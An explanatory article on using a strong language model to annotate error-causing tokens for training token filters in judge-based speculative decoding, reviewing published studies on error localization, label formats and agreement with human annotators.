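# Using a strong language model to label the tokens that cause errors, and where its labels are too imprecise

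## What an error-causing token is, and why anyone labels it

An error-causing token is a word, or a piece of a word, that makes a language model's answer wrong. Researchers label such tokens mainly for two reasons. The labels can be used to train a model on the exact points where its solutions go wrong. They can also help speed up a large model by showing which parts of its text a smaller model could write without making the result worse. A strong language model can produce the labels by comparing a wrong answer with a right one and marking the words at fault, at a small fraction of the cost of large-scale automated tests. Whether its labels are good enough depends on the use. Much of the evidence comes from speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up text generation.

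### How speculative decoding works

A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. Meta's Llama 3.1 models, for instance, have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. To write, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Either way, a 300-token answer takes 300 consecutive runs of the model, and each run of a very large model is slow.

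Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, started from two observations. Much of any text is easy enough for a far smaller model to guess. And a large model often spends its time fetching data from memory rather than doing arithmetic, so it can score several tokens at once in about the time it needs to write one. Their method pairs a small, fast draft model with the large target model whose output the user actually wants:

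1. The draft model writes a block of tokens, say five, one after another.
2. The target model processes the whole block in a single pass and computes, for each position, the probabilities it would have given the next token itself.
3. Working from left to right, the algorithm keeps each draft token with probability min(1, P_target / P_draft), where the two P's are the probabilities that the two models gave that token.
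4. At the first rejection the algorithm discards the token and everything after it, and draws a replacement from an adjusted version of the target model's probabilities. If the whole block survives, the target model adds one more token.

A made-up example shows why the rule works. Suppose only two continuations are possible, "plus" and "+". The draft model gives "plus" a probability of 0.6 and "+" 0.4, while the target model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The draft model proposes "+" 40% of the time, and the algorithm always keeps it, because its probability is higher under the target model. The draft model proposes "plus" 60% of the time, and the algorithm keeps half of those (0.3 / 0.6). It replaces the other half with "+", the only token whose probability the draft model set too low. The output is therefore "plus" 30% of the time and "+" 70%, which matches the target model's probabilities. Leviathan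 and colleagues prove that the output matches the target model's probabilities for any pair of models.

Under greedy decoding, the rule reduces to keeping the longest run of draft tokens that match the target model's top choice at every position, as *SpecPilot* (2026) describes. Engineers call such a system lossless, though numerical rounding can still change a token when two candidates nearly tie.

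The time this saves depends on how often the target model accepts draft tokens. If it accepts each with probability *a*, independently, and the draft model writes blocks of *k*, then one pass of the target model yields (1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) / (1 − *a*) tokens on average. For *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 5 that is about 3.7 tokens, compared with one per pass without drafting. Leviathan and colleagues measured speed-ups of two to three times on T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that at 80% acceptance a provider gets 66% more throughput from Llama 3 70B (70 billion parameters), and twice the throughput from Llama 3.1 405B (405 billion), at the same cost per token. Gains of this size give providers good reason to want higher acceptance rates.

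### Harmless mismatches and judge decoding

A mismatch is a position where the draft and target models would choose different next tokens. Many mismatches are harmless. In an example from *JuDi* (Sun, Li et al., 2026), the draft model writes "6+1=7" where the target model would have written "6 plus 1 equals 7", which means the same thing. But if the target model gives "+" a low probability, the check will probably reject it and every draft token after it.

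The standard check measures how closely a text resembles what the target model would have written, so it can reject a correct text almost at once, and better drafts do not prevent this. In *Judge Decoding*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write complete answers to conversational, mathematical and programming questions. Llama 3.1 405B, the target model, accepted an average of about two tokens before the first rejection. It also rejected a substantial share of the tokens in passages from Wikipedia. Earlier systems mostly drafted seven tokens or fewer at a time because drafting more was usually wasted work.

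Their remedy, judge decoding, adds a second test. While checking the block, the target model computes a hidden state for each draft token, a list of numbers that encodes the token in its context. These numbers carry traces of error. When Bachmann and colleagues forced Llama 405B to begin an answer with the claim that the capital of France is Berlin, the model then retracted the claim as a joke and named Paris. So they trained a token filter (the papers call it a "judge"), a small classifier that uses the hidden state to score how acceptable the token is. The algorithm keeps a draft token if it passes either the standard check or the filter. With Llama 8B drafting for Llama 405B, the average number of tokens per pass rose from 6.3 to 19.7, and accuracy barely changed on the benchmarks they ran.

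Using the filter means losing the mathematical guarantee. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) works out what replaces it. If the draft model gives a token no more probability than the target model does, the algorithm accepts it as before. If the draft model gives it more, a token that passes the filter is output as often as the draft model proposes it, and the old rule applies to a token that fails. Bachmann and colleagues warn that a filter might let through harmful text from the draft model that the target model would never have produced. They saw no such case, but they did not look hard for one.

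The quality of the output therefore depends on the filter, which depends on its training labels. *Revisiting Lossy Verification* trained the same kind of filter on different mixtures of mathematical and programming examples. Average accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 83% when mathematics outweighed code nine to one and 64% when the proportions were reversed. The code-heavy filter was also more permissive, accepting 10.6 tokens per step against 8.6. The paper attributes the drop in accuracy to the quality of the supervision. The results show that the wrong training can greatly reduce accuracy, but they are only indirect evidence about labels, because the experiment varied the subject of the examples and not the accuracy of their labels.

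### Two meanings of "error-causing"

Training a filter requires examples of tokens it should reject, and "error-causing" covers two kinds. A *local error* is a token or phrase that is wrong in its context, whether or not it affects the final answer. A token is *outcome-changing* if the final answer changes when the token is replaced and a model regenerates the rest. Papers call these tokens "critical", "important" or "pivotal". A careful reader can find local errors, but outcome-changing tokens are much harder to find by reading because their effect depends on text that no model has written yet.

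In an invented problem, a shirt costs $20. The shop cuts the price by 10% and then raises the new price by 10%. What does the shirt cost now? The right answer is $19.80, because the cut lowers the price to $18 and the increase adds 10% of $18, which is $1.80. The error-causing token is in bold.

| | The token changes the final answer | The token leaves the final answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Local error** | "10% of 20 is **3**." The solution carries on from $17 and ends at $18.70. | "10% of 20 is **3**. No, it is 2." The solution carries on from $18 and ends at $19.80. |
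| **No local error** | "**Overall**, the price goes down 10% and up 10%, so nothing changes." The solution ends at $20. With "First" in that place, it would have gone step by step to $19.80. | "The price **drops** to $18." The target model would have written "falls". The solution ends at $19.80 either way. |

Both cells of the top row contain the same false "3" and differ only in what the model wrote next. "Overall" is a harder case because the word itself isn't wrong. An annotator would mark "nothing changes", which would correctly identify the local error, but the solution has already gone wrong by then.

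Both awkward cells have counterparts in real models. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, describes a search for single tokens at which the chance of a correct solution jumps or drops sharply. In its mathematical example, these tokens "often are not actual mistakes" but choices that lead down a worse path. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) gives a similar example, in which the word "owed" sends the deduction the wrong way. The paper reports generating 64 continuations from every token of 100 wrong solutions to MATH problems and finding a critical token in every solution. It also found one in 99 of 100 wrong solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In some solutions, the critical token was not the token that contained the error.

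Recovery from a false step is common too, at least when the model that continues is strong. *AutoJudge* (Garipov, Velikonivtsev and colleagues, 2025) swapped single tokens from a 1-billion-parameter draft model into the answers of a 70-billion-parameter target model, which then wrote the rest. Fewer than 1% of the tokens changed the final answer. Many of the swaps were presumably harmless changes in wording, but the target model also corrected serious errors. Problems arose when several mistakes accumulated. In a search that kept earlier harmless swaps in place, about 20% of mismatches changed the outcome on GSM8K, and about 5% did on programming tasks.

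Neither a token's surface form nor the model's uncertainty reliably shows whether the token will cause an error. Garipov and colleagues tried a rule that protected only digits, operators and common variable names and accepted every other mismatch. Accuracy on GSM8K was 65%, compared with about 83% for the same pair of models under nearly strict checking. The rule had missed planning and logical steps that contain no computation. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that a model may split its probability between "company" and "company's". Measured by uncertainty, that position looks like a fork in the reasoning, even though the choice doesn't affect the reasoning.

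Whether a token changes the outcome also depends on which token replaces it, which model writes the rest and, under sampling, chance. Garipov and colleagues replace the target model's token with the draft model's, which is the comparison that decoding requires. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025), which selects tokens for training, uses a stricter test. It counts a token in a correct solution as critical only if every reasonable alternative leads to a wrong answer. The Phi-4 team also labelled tokens for training, and built pairs of single tokens, one that raises the probability of success and one that lowers it. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) defines its tokens by a fall in the estimated probability of success that is larger than a margin for random variation between continuations. All of these methods need a final answer that someone can check.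 For tasks without one, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SelfJudge*, compare the response before and after the swap and test whether the meaning stays the same.

### Precision and recall

Two standard measures of a token filter are precision, the share of the tokens it picks out that belong to the target class, and recall, the share of that class that it picks out. Both depend on which class is the target, and papers on judge decoding choose different ones. For Bachmann and colleagues a "positive" is a correct token, so a false positive is a bad token that the filter accepted. Garipov and colleagues look for the important tokens, and set their threshold so that the filter catches at least 90% of them. Sun and colleagues write of decoding that requires "high precision (i.e., minimal quality degradation)", where precision refers to the tokens the filter accepts.

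The last sense, in which high precision means that almost all accepted tokens are harmless, is the useful one for decoding. In an invented example, a filter faces 1,000 mismatches, of which 200 change the outcome, about the proportion on GSM8K. It rejects 180 of those 200 and 300 of the 800 harmless ones. It therefore accepts 520 tokens, of which 500 are harmless, so its precision on accepted tokens is 96%. For the same decisions, its precision on rejected tokens is 180 out of 480, or under 38%.

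If the filter misses 40 outcome-changing tokens instead of 20, precision among the accepted tokens falls only from 96% to 93%, but twice as many tokens that can ruin an answer get through. The filter needs high recall on the outcome-changing tokens to keep precision high without rejecting nearly everything.

Missing an outcome-changing token can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A false alarm only slows decoding, because the target model's own token is used and the draft model starts a new block from there. A filter that must lose almost no accuracy can therefore reasonably tolerate a great many false alarms. But if it rejects every mismatch, the result is ordinary speculative decoding, with no missed tokens and no further gain in speed.

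### Where the labels come from

Researchers have obtained labels for these filters in three ways. Bachmann and colleagues reviewed 500 pairs of correct and wrong answers by hand and marked where each wrong answer went wrong. Sun and colleagues used an annotator model. They gave Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba, a question with a correct and a wrong answer and instructed it to mark the tokens that caused the error. Garipov and colleagues used regeneration. They swapped a token, had the target model write the rest, and recorded whether the final answer changed. This produces a counterfactual label.

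People and annotator models both work by reading, so they can most directly report local errors, while regeneration tests the outcome itself. Bachmann and colleagues also considered using an annotator model, but wrote in a footnote that language models "proved to be too imprecise" for the job.

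## Asking a strong model to mark the errors

Sun and colleagues sampled 2,000 GSM8K training problems that the target model had solved and the draft model had got wrong. For each problem, they gave Qwen3-Max the question and both solutions and told it to return the wrong solution unchanged except for a marker before and after each error. They then trained a token filter on these marks.

The one-page prompt instructs the annotator to find where the reasoning fails, not just where the two texts differ, and to ignore differences of style. The annotator should mark "ONLY the specific tokens that introduce the error", and mark each error separately if there are several. Three worked examples follow. Other researchers have made different choices on nearly every one of these instructions.

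Every draft solution in the set ends in a wrong answer, so the annotator never sees a solution that makes a mistake and then corrects it, like "10% of 20 is 3. No, it is 2." This suits a search for tokens that change the outcome, but it also means that the annotator must always find an error, and the prompt has no option for "no error".

### With or without a reference solution

A reference shows the annotator that the answer is wrong and what a correct solution looks like. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested how much knowing the correct final answer helps. They collected 237 solutions by three frontier models to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and had eight models look for errors with and without the correct answer. One of the eight had also written a third of the solutions. When given the correct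 answer, the models flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong final answers. They found no evidence of improvement on solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, but there were only 24 of these. Knowing the answer therefore helped mainly with noticing that a conclusion was wrong. Qwen3-Max didn't need that help, because its prompt already labels the draft solution as wrong.

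When Yeadon and colleagues presented a wrong answer as the known correct one, the share of sound solutions that the models flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the models placed the error at a step in the middle of the reasoning, not at the conclusion. So a model that treats an answer as wrong will often mark a plausible step as the error. Published answer keys can also be wrong. Of the 99 questions that the team reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense.

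Sun and colleagues took their reference solutions from the target model and verified the final answers, but the steps can still be poor. One solution they print calls 18 miles an average distance and then gives the correct answer, 6.

How much does a full solution help with finding the exact place? Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked six models for the first wrong step in two collections of wrong solutions, one to GSM8K problems and one to harder MATH problems. Each model worked without a reference, then with the standard solution, and then with a corrected version of the wrong solution. To produce the corrected version, the model first rewrote the wrong solution with the standard one in view, keeping its method and changing only what it had to. These are the percentages of first errors that three of the models located:

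| Model | Problems | No reference | Standard solution | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | GSM8K | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | MATH | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | GSM8K | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | MATH | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | GSM8K | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | MATH | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

The standard solution helps less because it often doesn't line up with the wrong one. In one of the paper's examples, the wrong solution takes six steps and introduces an unknown *x*, while the standard solution takes three steps and uses plain arithmetic. The annotator therefore can't compare the two line by line.

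The rewriting can go badly. Qwen2.5-72B-Math scored poorly, and it often left the first error in place and added false steps later to reach the known answer, even though it could solve such problems well by itself. Across all the models, Srivatsa and colleagues found only a weak link between solving a problem and locating the error in someone else's attempt at it.

The target model's solutions in Sun and colleagues' set are the less helpful kind of reference, because the target model wrote them independently of the draft. Asking for a corrected draft first would take one more call per problem and might not help much today. The models in the table date from 2024, and LearnLM-1.5-Pro, which Google had tuned for teaching, gained little or nothing from the corrected version once it had the standard solution.

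### The first error or every error

Yeadon and colleagues wanted only the first false step. They avoided asking which step was most responsible for the final answer because they considered that a second and less reliable judgement. They counted any false claim about the problem, the physics or the earlier reasoning as an error. Trying an approach and dropping it did not count, though any false claim made along the way did.

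Careful readers disagree even on this narrower question. In a pilot with six annotators and 18 solutions, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. They were within one step of each other 64% of the time.

Sun and colleagues asked for every error, but it is unclear whether that includes errors inherited from earlier steps. In the shirt example, "10% of 20 is 3" leads to a price of $17 and then to $18.70. Both prices are wrong for the problem, yet each follows correctly from the number before it. The prompt defines an error as a token that "causes incorrect reasoning, wrong calculation, or false conclusion", which could be read as including or excluding them. Qwen3-Max seems to have done both. In one of the two annotated solutions that the paper prints, it left the inherited numbers unmarked, and in the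 other it marked them repeatedly.

A third scheme labels every token after the first error as bad. Sun and colleagues attribute it to the manual annotation by Bachmann and colleagues, and criticise it with an example in which only "Portugal" and "Poland" make the answer wrong, but every token after "Portugal" is labelled bad. The training data for a filter would then include many ordinary words labelled as errors.

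The first error probably matters most for decoding, because once the filter rejects it, the draft model never writes the rest of that wrong solution. This is a reason to keep the labels up to and including the first error and drop all later text from the training data. However, doing so also discards any independent second error, and true errors are scarce in the data.

### Tokens, phrases or whole steps

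The prompt's worked examples are inconsistent about how much to mark. In the first, the markers enclose only the "9" given as the answer to 5 + 3. In the third, they enclose only "Munich", given as the capital of Germany. In the second, five shirts take five hours to dry outside, and the wrong answer is that 30 shirts would take 30 hours because each needs an additional hour. Here the markers enclose 15 of the answer's 18 words, leaving out only the opening "It would take".

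Marking the first "30", perhaps along with the false reason, would have been enough to follow the prompt's instruction. The example also marks "hours to dry 30 shirts", even though the same words appear in its correct answer. An annotator that follows this example will mark whole clauses, and every harmless word in a marked clause will then be treated as an error in training.

Smaller units are also harder to locate. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters find the errors in their own wrong solutions. The models either wrote numbered steps and later gave the number of the first wrong one, or wrote running text and later quoted the wrong passage word for word. The researchers then cut each solution at the point the model had identified. The part before the cut was free of errors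 in 60–80% of the numbered solutions, depending on the model, and in about 42% of the running-text solutions, where the models tended to point too late.

Part of the gap arises because the model's quotations must match the text exactly. Only 33.5% of the running-text cases gave usable positions for both the model's quotation and the reference it was compared with, because a changed comma or space is enough to break the match. When the model was asked for step numbers, fewer than half of its replies cleanly followed the requested format. They still always gave a usable position, partly because a fallback rule took the last whole number in the reply when the model ignored the format.

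Other features of the experiment make the size of the gap uncertain. The two conditions used different solutions, because writing in steps changes what a model writes. Naming a step that was too early counted as a success, so a model that always chose step 1 would have had a perfect score. The larger models' choices clustered around the reference step, though, so this doesn't explain their results. The reference step also came from models. Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini each looked for the first error, and when they disagreed on the step, Samanta and colleagues used the earliest one named.

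Those three reference models had the task closest to Qwen3-Max's, since they were reading other models' mistakes. All three named the same step in 51% of cases, and came within one step of each other in 74%. When they quoted text, they were counted as agreeing if their quotations fell within a tenth of the solution's length of each other, which happened in 58% of the cases where all three quotations were usable. In a 300-token solution, a tenth is 30 tokens, which can easily be a whole sentence.

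Decoding needs labels finer than whole steps. Sun and colleagues compared decisions about single tokens with decisions about whole steps, using a filter that needs no labels and rejects a mismatch when the two models' probabilities for the next token differ too much. For step decisions, they treated each line of the solution as a step and averaged the difference over it. At about 13 accepted tokens per pass of the target model, accuracy on GSM8K was 87.5% with token decisions and 85.6% with step decisions. At about 20 accepted tokens, it was 83.1% and 78.6%. One bad token in a long step hardly changes the average, so the filter accepts the whole step. When the filter does reject a step, it also discards the good tokens in it.

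This experiment varied the decisions, not the training labels. Still, a filter that judges single tokens can learn little from a label that covers a whole line. One could first ask the strong model for the wrong step, and then for the words in that step that cause the error. A misplaced label would then at least fall in the right part of the solution.

### How the annotator returns its marks

A language model can identify a position in its input only by writing more text, which a script must then match to the original. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) compares the usual ways of doing this on several tasks. The table gives GPT-5-mini's F1 scores on three of the tasks. F1 combines precision and recall into one percentage, calculated here by counting the characters that the model's spans (continuous stretches of text marked as one unit)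 share with the correct ones.

| What the model returns | Main weakness | Grammar errors | Translation errors | Repeated patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole text with tags around each span | Inexact copying | 37.4 | 12.2 | 73.0 |
| A list of quoted spans | Inexact copying, repeated text | 22.4 | 12.1 | 48.4 |
| Quoted spans, each with an occurrence number | Inexact copying, miscounting | 26.7 | 12.3 | 76.4 |
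| Character positions | Miscounting | 7.7 | 8.0 | 48.8 |
| Character positions, with the position written before each input word | Cluttered input | 27.1 | 11.3 | 83.2 |

Bare character positions are clearly a poor choice. Quoted spans are ambiguous when the quoted text repeats, as the last column shows. There, the model had to pick out particular occurrences of a pattern in random words, and a quotation alone doesn't identify which one. Mathematical solutions have the same problem, since a number like 18 may appear five times and be wrong only once.

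Tagging the whole text avoids this, which is a good reason to use inline markers, as Sun and colleagues do, but this format needs the most output. By Semin and colleagues' formulas, marking one 10-character error in a 1,000-character solution takes about 1,028 characters with tags, 52 with a quotation and 17 with positions.

Tagging also depends on exact copying, but models tend to correct typos and capitalization as they copy, and sometimes false statements too. If the model copies "10% of 20 is 3" as "10% of 20 is 2", the error it was supposed to mark disappears from the text. Sun and colleagues' prompt includes an instruction to keep all the original text and spacing, but the model may not always follow it.

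Semin and colleagues built a stricter method to prevent misquotation. While the model writes a quotation, their program allows only tokens that continue some stretch of the input, so every quotation matches the source. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on grammar errors from 12.1 to 17.4. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities, so it didn't work with GPT-5-mini, and it does nothing about repeated text.

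The translation scores are the most discouraging for error labelling. They were all low, and the format made almost no difference, except for bare positions. This was partly because a span counted only if the model also correctly classed the error as minor or major, but ignoring the class raised the scores only to between 19 and 28. The hard part was deciding what counts as an error and where it begins and ends.

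### From marked text to token labels

Suppose the annotator has returned a wrong solution with markers in it. A script can turn this into token labels in four steps:

1. It removes the markers and notes the character positions at which each span began and ended.
2. It compares the remaining text with the original solution. If they differ, the positions are only estimates. Semin and colleagues then search the original for the marked words and take the occurrence nearest to the estimated position.
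3. It lists the character positions of every token in the original, using the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) of the model whose text it is labelling.
4. It labels as an error each token that a span covers.

*SiniticMTError* (2025), a dataset of translation errors in Chinese languages, has the model return both a tagged copy and a structured list of errors. This rules out positions that are off by one character, as long as the copy is exact.

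Qwen3-Max and the Llama models split text into tokens differently, so an annotator asked to mark tokens can only mark words and characters. The same text can also have two valid tokenizations. In Semin and colleagues' example, "Hello." may be "Hello" and "." when it is a model's input, but "Hel", "lo" and "." when a model generates it. It is therefore safer to store the tokens that the draft model produced than to tokenize its finished text again.

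Spans may also begin or end inside a token. If the annotator marks the 7 in "17" and the tokenizer treats "17" as one token, the script needs a rule for whether to label that token. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) labels a token as wrong if any of its characters lies in a span. Labelling only tokens that lie wholly inside a span would miss the error in "17". *LEMON*'s rule catches more of the true errors but also labels some harmless neighbouring tokens as wrong.

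Bar-Shalom and colleagues also checked their labels, in more detail than most teams do. They were training a monitor to detect hallucinations, meaning claims that the source text contradicts or doesn't support. Qwen2.5-32B read each response alongside its source and returned a list of quoted spans. A script discarded any quotation that didn't appear in the response. The researchers then checked 90 responses with 220 marked spans by hand.

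All 220 spans matched the text at their recorded positions, but the script had already discarded the quotations that didn't match. The check also wouldn't detect a repeated phrase matched at the wrong occurrence.

The annotator's most common mistake was marking too much text. In one restaurant description, for example, it marked free Wi-Fi, outdoor seating and take-out service as unsupported, though the source listed all three. These false alarms were concentrated in answers to questions and descriptions of businesses, and were much rarer in summaries of news articles. Clear cases of a missed error were rare in all three kinds of text.

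The marked spans were usually whole clauses. Bar-Shalom and colleagues regard this as fairly harmless because the imprecision stays within the clause. That is reasonable for their monitor, which groups tokens into windows of eight and treats a window as hallucinated if any token in it is. A token filter for decoding needs more precise labels, because it must learn that one number in the clause is wrong and the words around it are fine.

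One fault came from the script rather than the annotator's judgement. Qwen2.5-32B sometimes listed a span and then took it back in the explanation below the list. For example, it listed "The magazine issued an apology", then explained that the source supported it. The script read only the list, so the sentence kept its label. A search of the full test set found 49 probable cases among 2,967 spans, or 1.7%.

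A different output format could prevent most of these problems. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) describes a set-up in which the model must give a reason with each quoted span. For models that think at length before answering, the script removes the thinking and keeps only the last valid list, so it ignores any earlier list the model has revised. Sun and colleagues required the model to return only the marked solution, so there is no explanation to contradict the marks. However, this also prevents the model from working through the problem in its reply before marking errors, and Semin and colleagues found that models sometimes did worse when a rigid format prevented this.

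## Checking the marks against people and against outcomes

Researchers can check a model's error marks by comparing them with marks made by people, or by correcting the marked words and seeing whether the final answer changes. The two checks can give different results because a local error may not affect the final answer. Most published figures come from comparisons with people, and many are for whole steps, which are easier to score than words.

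### Where the claim of imprecision comes from

Bachmann and colleagues say in part of one footnote that language models were too imprecise for this job. The footnote includes no model name, prompt or error rate. It cites an earlier paper, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* by Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), which ran a rather different test.

Tyen and colleagues collected 2,186 solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects that change hands. For four of these kinds, at least three people without special expertise looked for the first mistake in each solution. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.98 or higher, where 1 is perfect. Of the five language models given the same task, GPT-4 did best. It answered 52.9% correctly when it judged each step in a separate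 call and 39.8% when it read the whole solution and answered once.

The models in that test had no reference solution and weren't told whether the final answer was wrong, so their task was harder than Qwen3-Max's in that respect, though they only had to name a step. The paper gives the footnote some general support, but it didn't measure how precisely a model can mark words in an answer it has been told is wrong.

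Its main finding is also out of date. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran newer models on the same puzzles in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* The table shows the percentage of solutions for which each model identified the correct location.

| Model | Bracket sequences | Logical deduction | Arithmetic | Shuffled objects | Word sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
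| GPT-4 | 17.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, Instruct version | 15.2 | 57.2 | 76.0 | 82.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-30B, Thinking version | 38.1 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 50.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.5 | 78.3 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 50.7 |
| o3 | 88.7 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 64.3 |

Averaged over the five puzzles, o3 scores 84% and GPT-4 scores 40%. This comparison slightly overstates the newer models' advantage, because the GPT-4 row matches the results that Tyen and colleagues got when the model answered once for the whole solution. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step separately, it reached 90.7% on shuffled objects, although the same prompt lowered its score on logical deduction to 10.3%. Still, o3 was far ahead on most of the puzzles, and it is now an old model too.

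The two Qwen3 models in the table both have 30 billion parameters, but the Thinking version reasons at length before it answers. It located about half of the word-sorting mistakes, while the Instruct version located almost none. Sun and colleagues told their annotator, Qwen3-Max, to output only the marked solution, so it may also have lost some accuracy by not reasoning first. The loss may have been small on GSM8K, though, since the two Qwen3 versions scored nearly the same on arithmetic.

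### Locating the first wrong step in mathematics

The usual test for mathematics is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. The model under test must identify only the earliest wrong step in each solution, or report that there is none.

Even experts often disagree about the earliest error. ProcessBench's annotators had doctoral-level mathematical expertise and could consult a reference solution. Three of them labelled each solution, and up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. If no three of the five agreed, the team discarded the solution. It discarded about 30% of all solutions. Among the remaining solutions with errors, the first three annotators had all agreed on 67% of those for GSM8K problems and 48% of those for Omni-MATH, the hardest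 set. Because ProcessBench contains only errors that three experts agreed on, a model's score on it probably overstates how well the model would do on an arbitrary wrong solution.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) studies whether small models notice their own mistakes. It used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first error in thousands of solutions, giving it the reference solution and the right answer. On 100 ProcessBench solutions with errors, from the GSM8K and MATH parts, Claude named the exact step in 85 cases and came within one step in 94. It also correctly passed 97 of 100 solutions without errors. Theron then checked 30 of the study's own wrong solutions by hand, without seeing Claude's answers, and agreed with Claude on 28. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for agreement is wide, from 79% to 98%, and only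 one person did the checking.

GPT-4o with a standard solution did much worse in the test by Srivatsa and colleagues, but that test used different solutions, so progress may explain only part of the gap.

Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) report an apparently opposite result in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*. In their test, GPT-5 found only 4.8% of the first errors in ProcessBench's GSM8K solutions and 7.4% in its MATH solutions. Random guessing would do better, since the GSM8K solutions with errors average 5.3 steps and a guess would be right about one time in five.

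The most likely explanation is a mix-up in numbering. ProcessBench counts steps from 0. A model that counts from 1 will be off by one step on nearly every error, but it will still do well on solutions without errors, where the expected answer is −1 under either numbering. GPT-5 got 97% and 87% of those right. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 describes the same mistake that the human annotators marked but calls it step 3 instead of step 2. The paper also reports that GPT-5 solved only 30.5% of the MATH problems, which is implausibly low for that model. These results are therefore poor evidence that GPT-5 can't locate errors.

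A high score can also mislead if errors tend to fall in the same place. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) examined records of AI agents working on scientific tasks. Of the 116 runs that contained an error, 68.1% had their first error at the first step. A program that always answered "the first step" would score 68.1%, while a random guess would score about 7%. The paper attributes part of this to its set-up, in which the first real action is usually a tool call. Errors in ProcessBench's GSM8K and MATH solutions also come early, but they are spread over roughly the first four steps, so no fixed guess is likely to come near 85%.

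### Agreement on spans

Agreement on spans is much lower than agreement on steps, between people as well as between people and models.

*LLMs as Span Annotators* compared six models from 2024 and early 2025 with human annotators on three tasks. The tasks were to mark translation errors, propaganda techniques in news articles, and errors in short texts written from data, such as weather forecasts and football reports. Its F1 score gives partial credit for overlapping characters, but only if the error category matches. On the texts written from data, Llama 3.3 scored 18% and a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size scored 23%.

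Those scores are low, but on that task o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking mostly matched or exceeded the agreement between two human annotators. Propaganda was harder for the models, which were compared there with experts choosing from 18 categories. On a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect, the experts scored 0.31 with each other and the best model scored 0.16 against them.

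Marks can be correct even when agreement is low, so the researchers also checked whether each mark in a sample was correct. Of 216 marks made by models, they judged 49.5% correct and another 9.2% partly correct. Of the marks from models that reason before answering, they judged 56.4% correct. Of 108 marks made by crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test, they judged 45.3% correct.

The two samples aren't quite comparable, because half of the models' marks came from the difficult propaganda task, while all the human marks came from the data-based texts. The researchers also drew equally from every error category, so rare kinds of error counted as much as common ones and the percentages don't give an overall accuracy. But the comparison makes it hard to treat the crowdworkers' marks as the truth, because a model can evidently be right about an error that the human annotator missed or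 marked differently. Even the model marks that the researchers judged correct overlapped only 24% with the human marks when the category had to match, and 51% when it didn't.

Removing the detailed guidelines from the prompt lowered Llama 3.3's score on a small development set from 20% to 11%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 25% to 20%. Telling Llama 3.3 to reason step by step cut its score to 9%, because the reasoning led it to leave real errors unmarked. So extra reasoning helps some annotators and hurts others, perhaps depending on whether their training included long reasoning.

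Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied one-sentence hotel advertisements that a language model had written from longer descriptions. Crowdworkers and models marked claims that were misleading, or that the description contradicted or didn't support. Two people read each text. The table scores one set of human marks and the marks of two models against the other human set, which is treated as correct. All figures are percentages.

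| Hotel descriptions | Who marked | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, ignoring error type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Other crowdworkers | 17.9 | 22.3 | 19.9 | 34.0 |
| Longer | GPT-4o | 6.8 | 14.1 | 9.2 | 19.2 |
| Longer | Gemma 3 | 8.2 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 15.7 |
| Shorter | Other crowdworkers | 10.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 28.4 |
| Shorter | GPT-4o | 10.8 | 23.2 | 14.7 | 27.0 |
| Shorter | Gemma 3 | 8.5 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 19.7 |

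The paper concludes that no model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. This holds for every model on the longer descriptions, and for Gemma 3 on the shorter ones too. But on the shorter descriptions, GPT-4o scored higher than the other crowdworkers when the error type had to match, and slightly lower when it didn't have to. With the second set of human marks as the reference, GPT-4o and the people scored about the same.

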